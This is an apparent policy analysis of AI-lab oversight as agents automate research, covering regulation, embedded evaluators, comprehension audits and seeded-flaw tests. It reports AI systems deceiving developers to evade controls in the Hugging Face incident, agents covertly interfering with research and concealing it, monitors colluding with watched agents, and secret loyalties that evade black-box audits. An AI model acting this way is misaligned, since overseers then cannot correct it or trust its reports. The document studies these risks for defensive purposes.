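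The law also requires them to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The office can keep these summaries from the public. Staff who work on serious risks are legally protected if they report certain dangers to the authorities, which gives the state a source of information that management doesn't control.

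An official who reads a summary sees only the company's account of its own assessment. SB 53 doesn't entitle the state to read agents' transcripts or question the engineer who approved a change, and it doesn't require an independent audit. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The faulty scoring program would fall well short of that definition unless someone could connect it to such a danger.

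Developers may not have to report even a serious failure of oversight. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident without injuries can also count if the model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack met that test. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, which is small for companies with revenues in the tens of billions.

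New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety documents. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. In Europe, companies that have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have committed to sharing safety and security reports on their models with the European Commission's AI Office. Those reports concern models that a company places on the European market, so a lab may never need to report on an agent it keeps for its own research.

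| Measure | Status | What it could tell outsiders about work inside a lab |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | How the lab says it manages risk from internal use; the state also gets summaries of its assessments |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | The lab's safety documents and reports of incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies choose whether to sign | Reports to the AI Office on models for the European market |
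| White House Accord | Voluntary | Depends on what the outside auditors may examine and publish |
| FRONTIER Act, United States | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Safety frameworks, with a role for independent verification organisations |
| California Government Operations Agency's proposal | Recommendation of November 2026 | Automation levels of the lab's research |

Congress is also considering the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency powers over AI, while the FRONTIER Act, also a House bill, would give such powers to the Secretary of Commerce. To use these powers well, either secretary would need to know what a lab's agents were doing. In the Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy to develop containment protocols and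 contingency plans. In California, SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for the state to approve private organisations that would certify developers' safety practices.

Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed rules mostly don't require labs to give specific information about which functions they have handed to agents. The California agency's proposal would address part of this by requiring labs to report automation levels. Regular figures on a common scale would let the state compare labs, which it can't do while each lab chooses its own measures. The state would also need evidence of how well people review the work, because automation levels don't measure that.

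Authorities can already demand some information without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI labs and can legally compel companies to produce documents. Congress can issue subpoenas, and Zvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena the full METR report. Such investigations can reach records that SB 53 doesn't cover, but only if officials know what to ask for and choose to ask for it.

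The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives outsiders no comparable power. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump in September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Those are sensible parts of an oversight system, but the agreement is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If a signatory limited what its auditor could see, outsiders could do little beyond criticising it publicly.

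### Evaluators with a desk in the lab

Embedded evaluators could see much more than a regulator who receives summaries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company on 12 September 2026 to admitting them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

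The six evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, although Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. The evaluators must keep what they learn confidential, even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. These terms are better than those for the November assessment, which McCandlish describes as separate from the embedded programme. But they might not have made that assessment much more informative, because Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and the evidence it removed was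 similar to those details.

Only METR had this level of access in October. Anthropic's system has two lower tiers. In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in this tier by reviewing the August report's section on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. A lab could therefore truthfully say it has several outside evaluators even if most of them need its approval to publish anything.

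Labs can also influence evaluators through money. Anthropic had earlier named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should do no other significant business with the labs they assess. They are right, because a critical report could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation contract. METR has no such contract to lose, but Anthropic still chose it.

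Six people also can't examine much of a lab's work. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes this objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* and predicts that the team will spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Even if all six only read flagged transcripts for 40 hours a week, at 15 minutes each, they would get through 960 of the 100,000 that Anthropic's monitor flags. They could still learn a lot from a small sample of the cases that the automated filters discard, because Anthropic hasn't tested that filtering extensively.

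OpenAI's progress is less clear. Altman supports evaluators with employee-like access, but Reuters reported in October that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. OpenAI did let one employee each from METR and Redwood Research test its monitoring for three weeks that autumn. Their task was fixed, whereas an embedded evaluator could follow a concern over months and ask staff what they did about it.

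Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that the law prevents banks from removing their examiners. METR has access only because Anthropic voluntarily agreed to it, and no law obliges Anthropic to keep the evaluators if their findings become inconvenient. METR could tell the public if it lost access, and the risk of embarrassment might deter Anthropic from ending it. That deterrent would be weaker if other labs had never let evaluators in.

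## Who controls a lab that needs few people

METR has access to internal information at Anthropic because Anthropic's leaders chose to grant it. As agents do more of a lab's work, that kind of power over the company may shift to the agents, which have the most information about the work, or to a few executives who no longer need the cooperation of a large staff. Which happens depends largely on how closely the agents' aims match those of the people in charge.

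### The one who signs and the one who knows

An executive can approve every important plan in a lab and still decide very little. The standard explanation comes from two economists, Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Their model has a boss and a subordinate. Applied to an executive and an agent that proposes a training run, it works like this:

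1. Several plans are possible and look alike at first. At least one would be a disaster.
2. The agent studies the plans and usually learns which is which. The executive can study them too, but it costs her time.
3. If she has learned enough, she picks the plan she likes best, whatever the agent proposed. She then has both kinds of authority.
4. If she hasn't, choosing for herself is dangerous because she might pick the disaster. As long as the agent's aims overlap with hers, she does better to accept its proposal.
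5. She signs, and the agent has in effect decided.

Rubber-stamping is therefore a sensible choice for somebody who doesn't know enough, which is why telling executives to be more careful may achieve little.

Let *E* be the chance that the executive understands the options and *e* the chance that the agent does. Let *B* be the value to her of her best plan, and α the fraction of that value she gets on average if the agent's favourite plan goes ahead. Leaving aside the cost of her time, she can expect

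*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*,

and the agent decides in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases. The values in the table are invented, with *B* at 100 and *e* at 95%.

| | She understands half the plans | She understands one in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions the agent makes in effect | 48% | 90% |
| Value to her if α is 0.8 | 88 | 77 |
| Value to her if α is 0.3 | 64 | 32 |

If the agent's aims are close to hers, she loses only 11 points by giving up most of her control, which may seem worth it for the time she saves. But she loses half the value if their aims are further apart than she thinks.

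An executive who weighs her time correctly will also study the plans less as the agents improve. In the model, the benefit of understanding slightly more is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*. With α at 0.8 and *B* at 100, this expression falls from 60 when the agent understands the options half the time to 24 when it understands them 95% of the time.

In the model, the boss knows α, but a real lab has to guess it. Pistillo and colleagues note that no lab can guarantee that its agents are aligned, and that standard alignment tests recently failed to tell ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They also expect that once agents set research priorities, people will lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing and why. If so, the executive would find α hardest to estimate when agents were setting the priorities, which is also when she would rely on her estimate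 most.

The evidence that Aghion and Tirole's model applies to AI labs is indirect. The analysts who took a slanted agent's option 86% of the time behaved roughly as the model predicts, although they had only one project to study. Aghion and Tirole wrote about companies of people, and one of their main arguments for leaving subordinates alone applies poorly to AI agents. In their model, subordinates work harder when the boss interferes less, because they are more likely to get their way. Agents probably don't need that incentive, so close supervision would take time but do little to reduce their effort.

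An executive who doesn't understand a plan can also demand evidence before she approves it. If she knows that any plan that weakens monitoring would be harmful, she can refuse to sign until the agent shows that its plan doesn't do so. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the boss can verify once she has it. For example, she would need a test that her staff can rerun rather than the agent's assurance.

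Overseers' control also depends on when they see a proposal. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept what they are given if they wait for the finished documents. An executive who first sees a training plan on the day the chips become free will usually have to accept it too.

Some labs let agents act first and review their decisions afterwards. The boss then steps in only if she expects the damage to exceed the cost of reversing the decision. If cancelling a half-finished training run would waste $20 million of computing, she will leave in place a flaw that she expects to cost $15 million. Reviewing afterwards therefore suits small code changes, which are easy to undo, much better than training runs.

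### Copies that review copies

The executive might rely on a second opinion instead of her own understanding. Companies have long obtained one through separation of duties, the rule that no one person may both make a change and approve it. Banks use the rule against fraud, and labs use a version of it in code review. It works partly because two people rarely want the same things. An engineer who wanted to add harmful code would have to persuade a colleague who gains nothing from it and could lose his job. The colleague also knows different things and makes different mistakes.

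When one instance of a model writes a change and another approves it, the lab has formally followed a rule that requires a second reviewer. But the two instances had the same training, so they may miss the same errors, and if the model is misaligned, they may share the same misaligned goal. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a monitor might collude with the agents it watches.

An invented example shows how a shared blind spot limits review by copies of the same model. Suppose that 15 out of 100 flaws are of a kind the model can't recognise, and that each copy catches 90% of the other 85. One copy misses about 24 flaws, two copies miss about 16, and ten copies still miss 15. If the second reviewer were instead a different model with an equally large but unrelated blind spot, the two together would miss only five or six.

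That is the best case for using several vendors. Vendors train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so the true figure is probably between six and 16. A model from another company might also accept running a sample of the tests as a way to speed up a scoring program, and miss the same gap in the sample.

Using models from different vendors helps more if the danger is that somebody has tampered with a model. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that hidden loyalties would be uncorrelated across AI companies, so models from different companies could check one another. A person who corrupts one lab's model has no obvious way to corrupt a rival's. The loyalties would be less independent if a state had people inside several labs, and the post predicts that multiple states will have covert access by the time AI R&D is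 automated.

If a lab used a competitor's model as an independent reviewer, it would have to show that model its research code. Labs treat their training methods as trade secrets, so they would probably accept this only if they could run the other model on their own machines. They could do so with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, but if it is weaker than the lab's own model, it may miss flaws that the lab's model would catch.

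Easier measures restore less oversight. A lab can give copies of a model different permissions, so that the agent that writes a change can't merge it. That limits the damage from one agent's mistake, but helps little if every copy would make the same mistake. The lab can also hide the first agent's reasoning from the reviewer and tell the reviewer to look for faults. The reviewer then isn't swayed by the first agent's argument, but it still lacks whatever the model never learned.

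Discipline also works differently for agents. A company can dismiss an engineer who keeps merging broken code and keep the rest of the team. If one copy of a model does it, the other copies have the same weakness, and retraining the model changes how all of them work. The advantage is that a successful correction reaches every copy at once, whereas people have to learn it one by one. Agents also have no friends on the team whose changes they approve as a favour. Copies may therefore be better reviewers than people most of the time, but worse when the fault lies in the model they share.

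### Staff who can refuse

Reviewers and engineers also act as a check on the people above them. Anyone who wanted to seize power has needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse and sometimes did. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove that need. It describes three dangers: an AI workforce loyal to a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people with exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

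Their main concern is the takeover of a state, but a lab's leader depends on people in the same way. Suppose a chief executive wants to hide a dangerous test result, and each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of speaking out. If 1,000 people know, somebody almost certainly will. If 100 know, there is a 37% chance that nobody does, and if ten know, the chance is 90%. Real employees influence one another, so their chances of speaking out aren't independent. A leader can also choose the last ten for their loyalty. Even at a large lab today, few people may know about any one test.

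Staff can also resign, which hurts a lab that can't replace them. When agents do most of the work, a leader needs only enough people to administer the systems. Chan and colleagues list this as one way automation could weaken oversight, because a handful of people with few checks on them might decide whether to develop and release dangerous capabilities.

This seems to contradict Aghion and Tirole, whose model implies that executives will lose control to agents that know more than they do. Both can be right, depending on the value of α. If α is 1, an executive who understands one plan in twenty still gets 95 out of a possible 100, because the agents do what she would have done. If α is low, she still signs the plans, but the agents get what they want. Agents that faithfully serve whoever directs them would therefore make loss of control less likely but concentration of power more likely.

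A leader can't be sure that he can trust his AI agents. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who tries to seize power with AI has to trust it, because he can't easily also use people to keep it under control. He may therefore make it easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. This risk gives a cautious leader a selfish reason to keep a large staff, but it wouldn't deter one who is confident in his agents.

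### Loyalties nobody has disclosed

Colleagues might notice if a company's agents obeyed only the chief executive, but this would be harder to detect if the agents appeared to serve everyone. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users being told. The actor could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company.

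*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes how these loyalties can be narrow or broad. A model might act only on one specific trigger or look for opportunities in every conversation, and it might take one fixed action or use its own judgement about how to help whoever it is loyal to. The nearest public example is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in July 2025 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. The case shows what such behaviour could look like, but it is not evidence that anybody has planted a loyalty.

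In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open-weight models to be secretly loyal to one principal under particular conditions, then had auditors look for the loyalty. Auditors who could only question the models mostly failed to distinguish them from normal models, and asking directly never worked. Auditors did better if they knew whom the model might serve, and checking the training data worked best. A lab can check its own training data, but if the suspect is an executive, the people checking it may report to that executive.

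Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge in *AI Integrity* that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on somebody's behalf across many situations, although they think models may acquire these soon. The open loyalty of agents that follow their instructions seems a more immediate problem, and it requires no tampering with the model.

### Records and refusals

Agents might replace some of the protection that staff provide, because they leave fuller records, which could expose a leader's misconduct as well as the agents' own. A leader who asks agents to carry out a plot leaves a transcript of the request, while plotting with a few trusted colleagues may leave no evidence.

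*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* uses this point to argue that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misaligned AI. Anyone who wanted to plant a loyalty would most likely direct an automated researcher to do it, so a lab could look for the request in its human-AI chat logs. The list of people a model might plausibly serve is also short enough to check.

The argument is strong as long as someone independent reads the logs. Logs can replace a reluctant employee only if the lab's leader can neither delete them nor choose who reads them. An employee can go to a regulator or a journalist without being asked, and California's law protects some who do. But a transcript stays on the company's servers until someone with access opens it, and the executive under suspicion may decide who has access. Kwon and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can change a lab's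 training process might compromise the monitor.

Labs could also train agents to refuse illegal actions, even those that would serve the person they work for. This is the law-following AI proposal of O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises. The proposal borrows from agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. Agency law assumes that they have their own duty to obey the law, so that a boss can't profit by having others do the harm.

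Agents that refuse unlawful orders would in one respect be a better check than people. A frightened employee may give in, and a leader can keep asking until someone agrees. If refusal is part of the model, every copy refuses, and none depends on a salary. Thirty thousand such agents would be harder to get around than a staff in which a few people object.

Deciding what counts as unlawful is difficult. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legislators wrote existing laws for people. Some acts that are harmless when a person does them become harmful when agents do them at great speed and scale, and many laws depend on intent, which doesn't apply straightforwardly to an AI system. A more basic problem at a lab is that most ways of weakening oversight are legal. A chief executive may shrink the safety team, raise the threshold at which a monitor flags something, or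 cancel an outside evaluation, and a law-abiding agent would help with all three.

The same few people might also control the training that makes agents refuse. They could retrain the model or keep an unrestricted version for themselves, so somebody has to check which version is running. An agent that objects must also do so openly. In lab experiments described by Anthropic, some models that objected to the research interfered with it instead of refusing, and one concealed this until researchers questioned it. A lab can't rely on agents that behave this way as a check, even if their reasons are good.

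### How good the human checks were

Human oversight can be weak too, so it would be unfair to compare agents with an ideal staff. Aghion and Tirole treat such weakness as commonplace: shareholders have limited control over boards, top executives may dominate boards, and executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Humans at OpenAI advised on 27 June that the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack could continue.

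Staff can even use their power against formal oversight. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within days. The episode is good evidence that a lab's leaders depend on its staff, but it is unclear whether it made the company safer, since the board was meant to supervise him.

These failures weaken the case for keeping people throughout a lab, but they don't show that the lab could do without people. A check that works one time in ten can still deter a leader who has a lot to lose. The failures also had different causes in different teams, whereas a fault in a widely used model could disable many checks at once.

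Labs may still need many people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work (*AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). They compare this to industrialisation, when machines took over manual labour and many workers moved to operating and monitoring them. Companies would have a commercial reason to pay for this work, since poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. If they are right, a lab's leader will still depend on many people, who will be able to see what the agents are doing.

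Anthropic's engineers, who now mostly direct and review Claude, fit this description, as does the growth in OpenAI's safety work. But Narayanan and Kapoor are describing the whole economy over decades, and a few labs could behave differently for long enough to matter. Anthropic's staff already read only a tiny share of the flagged transcripts, and OpenAI's researchers said they would give up much of their team to keep the best coding agents. Even people who supervise agents all day may have only formal authority if they approve work they don't understand. Oversight therefore depends on whether supervisors know enough to disagree, as well as on how many there are.

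### What the staff letter shows

For now, lab employees still have a voice. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of competing labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

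The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A day later Zvi counted 1,224 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Around the same time, Altman told a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Lab leaders have since called for pacing development.

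It is hard to tell how much the staff had to do with that. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had shaken him, and it might have changed his mind without any letter. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives also signed, and Anthropic's chief executive was one of them. The signatories asked a government to prepare for a slowdown and didn't ask any employer to stop anything. The letter shows that staff at rival companies can organise in public and that their employers find it worthwhile to agree with them, but not that staff can make an unwilling leader change course.

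A letter from Google and OpenAI employees about military uses of AI comes closer to such a test. Their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement with the US Department of War that Anthropic had rejected, and the signatories wanted limits on it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes an explicit attempt to build solidarity between the companies, so that none would give in for fear that a competitor would do so first. AI agents don't build this kind of solidarity across companies, and nobody would want them to start without being asked.

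Both letters carried weight partly because the signatories are hard to replace. If a lab could run its research with agents and a tenth of the staff, the other nine tenths could still sign letters, but their threat to leave would lose most of its force. Those employees would also have less to report, because researchers who no longer read the code can't warn anyone about what is in it.

### Instructions, monitors and computing power

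As a lab comes to need fewer people, control passes to those whose decisions affect many agents at once, most obviously the people who write the agents' standing instructions. A manager who gave 30,000 employees a strange order would hear objections the same day, but a new sentence in the instructions shared by 30,000 agents could take effect in their next sessions, with perhaps only a few administrators knowing about it.

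The people who configure the monitors decide which behaviour everyone else learns about. Human reviewers at Anthropic read only what its filters pass on, so a modest change to a filter could hide a whole type of behaviour from them. The change would look like routine maintenance, and executives and embedded evaluators who relied on the remaining cases would have no reason to suspect that any were missing.

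Whoever allocates computing power decides which research happens. Even an independent safety team can't rerun a suspicious experiment without access to chips. Pistillo and colleagues worry about agents gaining this power. An agent with its own allocation of computing power could use it for work the company doesn't want, or steer research towards models that are harder to monitor.

In a lab with many staff, these powers usually belong to different departments, whose staff can tell each other what they notice. A smaller lab could easily give them to the same few administrators without meaning to. Separation of duties is most useful here because there are few enough decisions for people to read them all. A lab could require two people from different parts of the company to approve any change to the shared instructions or the monitors' settings, as Anthropic planned to do for access to model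 weights. Kwon and colleagues want strict limits on access to the training process to apply to executives too, which matters because an executive could otherwise order an administrator to make the change.

Agents already do some of the work inside AI labs, such as writing prompts for other agents. A lab's list of decisions that people must make themselves will probably cover large training runs and releases, but it may leave out instructions, filters and the division of chips between teams. The chief executive could then make every decision on the list herself while relying on information that agents selected and results from experiments that agents chose to fund.

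## Proposed checks and the case for each

An executive who relies on reports from AI agents needs some assurance that people still understand the work, or at least that the lab's checks catch mistakes in it. Researchers have proposed ways to test both. Others argue that AI reviewers that do well enough in tests could replace human ones. Labs have tried only a few of these ideas.

| Proposal | What it would tell a lab | Tried so far |
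|---|---|---|
| Comprehension audits | Whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it | No, but a design for a pilot exists |
| Seeded-flaw tests | What share of planted errors gets past monitors and people | On monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI; no published test of human reviewers |
| Time to remedy | How long a problem lasts after an agent causes it | OpenAI has published the times for a single incident |
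| Non-delegable decisions | Which approvals the lab will never leave to agents | Anthropic is considering required human approvals |
| Oversight metrics | How automation and review change over time | Labs publish some related figures |
| Hazard analysis | How controls can fail although every part works | On paper, for a composite lab |

### Examining the people responsible

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a comprehension audit that resembles the oral examination of a thesis. Each audit covers one contribution, meaning a piece of work that changes the lab's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may consist of hundreds of commits (saved changes to the code) across many pull requests, or of hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted the results answer for all of it, however much of it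 agents did.

1. Independent auditors follow the lab's research and choose a contribution, sometimes at random and sometimes because people seem to have reviewed it very little.
2. They study the code, experiments and records and prepare questions, without telling the team.
3. They call the team to a meeting at short notice. It lasts perhaps 90 minutes, and team members may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers.
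4. They grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The team can appeal, but any restrictions stay in force in the meantime.
5. After a failure, the lab pauses the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap.

If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the lab has to roll back the affected releases.

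How much the team must know depends on the subject. It needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process the team followed, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field understands. Team members can divide the knowledge between them, as long as somebody can answer each important question.

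For the slow scoring program, the auditors would ask which tests the sample leaves out and what a model could do undetected as a result. An engineer who had read only the agent's summary would probably fail, but one who knew exactly what the sample omitted and wrongly thought the omission harmless might pass. Bodkin and colleagues leave errors of scientific judgement to the auditors' recommendations, so an audit would catch ignorance more reliably than mistaken judgement.

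### How many audits a lab needs

Suppose that a share *f* of a lab's contributions would fail an audit. A contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance *p* of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, which gives

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*).

For a 25% failure rate and a desired 99% chance of detection, this is ln 0.01 / ln 0.75, or 16.01, so the lab needs 17 audits. For a 5% failure rate, it is 89.8, so the lab needs 90. The last row of the table applies the calculation to a rate that Bodkin and colleagues don't include.

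| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

Bodkin and colleagues expect two auditors to manage about two audits a week. At that pace, 17 audits take two months, 90 take most of a year and 459 take more than four years. Random audits can therefore serve their main purpose, which is to reveal that a lab has lost track of much of its research, but they would probably miss a few badly understood contributions. Auditors can improve their odds by choosing work that looks neglected. If a quarter of that work would fail, 17 audits are enough even in a lab where the overall rate is 5%. But the results would not show how common failures are across the lab, so Bodkin and colleagues want some of the work to be chosen at random.

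The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, a true failure rate of 25% would appear to be 12.5%, and the lab would need 35 audits instead of the planned 17. Even after 17 passes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 18% by the 3/*n* rule.

### Cramming, capture, competition and blame

A team that hears about an audit could hurriedly study its own work beforehand. To counter this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unexpected follow-up questions and records of what the team knew when it accepted the work. In one of their invented examples, a team answers the general questions well but fails on a follow-up. Short notice only helps if people can't learn the material in the time they have, and agents will probably get better at explaining code quickly. Cramming would at least mean that somebody understood the contribution,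 although too late to affect the decision to accept it.

Auditors who depend on a lab for fees or access have a reason to judge it favourably. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic would be natural candidates for auditors, but they have access only as long as the company agrees. Bodkin and colleagues prefer compulsory audits by outsiders whom the lab doesn't choose, with a separate board to check the auditors' work. Some of the legal basis may already exist. Pistillo and colleagues cite California's SB 813, on independent verification organisations, which the governor approved in September 2026. But few organisations have the expertise to do these audits, and most of those that do depend on labs' voluntary cooperation.

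Competition might lead a lab to soften the grades. The meetings would take little of the lab's time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 audits would take about 150 hours of lab staff's time, or seven hours each, and 1,000 hours of the auditors' time. The lab would be slowed more by the pauses after a failure and the time researchers spend learning what their agents did. If agents doubled their output and people had to understand all of it, the lab could go no faster than its people could learn. The audits exist partly to impose that limit, so a lab that thought its rivals were ignoring the limit would want to drop the audits. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that rules binding all the competing labs would be the strongest protection.

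Audits could also make engineers take the blame for systems they don't control, a position that Elish (2019) called a "moral crumple zone". An engineer whose manager expects her to run 300 agents has little chance of understanding everything they produce. Bodkin and colleagues therefore rule out disciplinary action and effects on performance reviews, and direct the consequences at the organisation. This is fair to the engineer, but it may weaken the sense of accountability that Bodkin and colleagues hope will make people check more carefully. A team whose release has been stopped will probably still feel some accountability, even if nobody is disciplined.

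Only a pilot could show how these pressures balance, and nobody has run one. The proposed pilot would last three months, with two outside auditors and no binding consequences. One criterion for success is that auditors who grade separately agree on at least 90% of their ratings. That threshold is too low if most teams pass, because two auditors who each passed 95% of teams at random would agree in 90.5% of cases.

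Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to find gaps. They could find out by secretly including a few volunteers who answer questions about another team's contribution. If the volunteers also passed, that would show the audit was too weak.

### Planting errors

Even a team that understands its work can overlook mistakes, so a lab also needs to know how many its reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues' November 2026 report proposes seeded-flaw tests of the whole monitoring chain. The lab would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, among the agents' ordinary work. It would then report the share that gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

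The US Transportation Security Administration already runs a similar test, projecting images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens of airport staff while they work and recording how often they notice. American clinical laboratories likewise have to process samples whose correct results only the tester knows. An AI lab would have to take more care, because a planted flaw that everybody missed could end up in a training run, whereas a picture of a gun is harmless. Somebody would have to track each flaw and remove it in time. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests probably overstate how often reviewers catch flaws, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

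Apollo Research has run tests of this kind on automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures of varying severity into real transcripts. No lab has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors escalate.

A single test of the whole chain might reveal little about how well the human reviewers catch flaws. With the invented rates used earlier (95% coverage, 80% flagging and 50% filtering), only 38 of 100 planted flaws would reach a reviewer. At Anthropic, where filters reduce 100,000 flags a week to about 50, perhaps none would. The lab would therefore also have to put flaws directly into the reviewers' queue. Five a week would take up a tenth of their usual load and give 100 results in 20 weeks, enough to distinguish reviewers who catch 90% of flaws from those who catch half.

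The results hold only for the kinds of flaw that the testers think to plant. A lab that planted only back doors, for example, would learn nothing about honest mistakes such as a badly chosen sample of tests. Chan and colleagues propose regularly counting the defects in AI-generated code and analyses, broken down by how much oversight each piece received. This could fill the gap because it includes errors that nobody thought to plant, but it misses those that nobody has found yet. The count can also mislead if a lab gives its riskiest changes the most review, because the most heavily reviewed work may then have the most defects.

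### From the agent's action to the remedy

Catching a problem helps only if somebody fixes it in time. Pistillo and colleagues propose that labs report three delays: from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the remedy. In the incident of 20 September at OpenAI, these delays were 15 minutes, 3 minutes and two and a half hours. The last made up almost 90% of the total, so a lab that reported only how quickly people reviewed flags would have left out most of the delay.

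The human steps could take far longer in a bigger incident. At 50 reviews a week, clearing the backlog of 5,000 flags that Pistillo and colleagues imagine would take 100 weeks, even if reviewers set aside all other cases. Clearing it in one week at 15 minutes a flag would take about 31 full-time reviewers. A large lab has that many capable people, but they would be much more useful if the lab had trained them in advance.

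Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a sudden increase in this time as an alarm and consider stepping in. This would work only if officials received the figures during the incident, so quarterly reports would be too slow.

A lab could also improve its figures without becoming safer, either by flagging less or by letting agents resolve the flags. Pistillo and colleagues want labs to report separately any flags that agents resolve without a person. Under-flagging is harder to detect, because a problem that no monitor flags is never counted. OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, so the measure could have looked excellent in July. Labs would therefore need to run a seeded-flaw test as well.

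### Decisions that agents may not make

Pistillo and colleagues also want each lab to list the consequential decisions it will leave to people however capable its agents become. Their candidates include approving a costly training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening oversight of agents and shutting agents down. They find it unclear which decisions any lab has committed to leaving to people. Anthropic said in a November amendment to its S-1, the registration document for its planned share sale, that it is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but it hasn't said which decisions.

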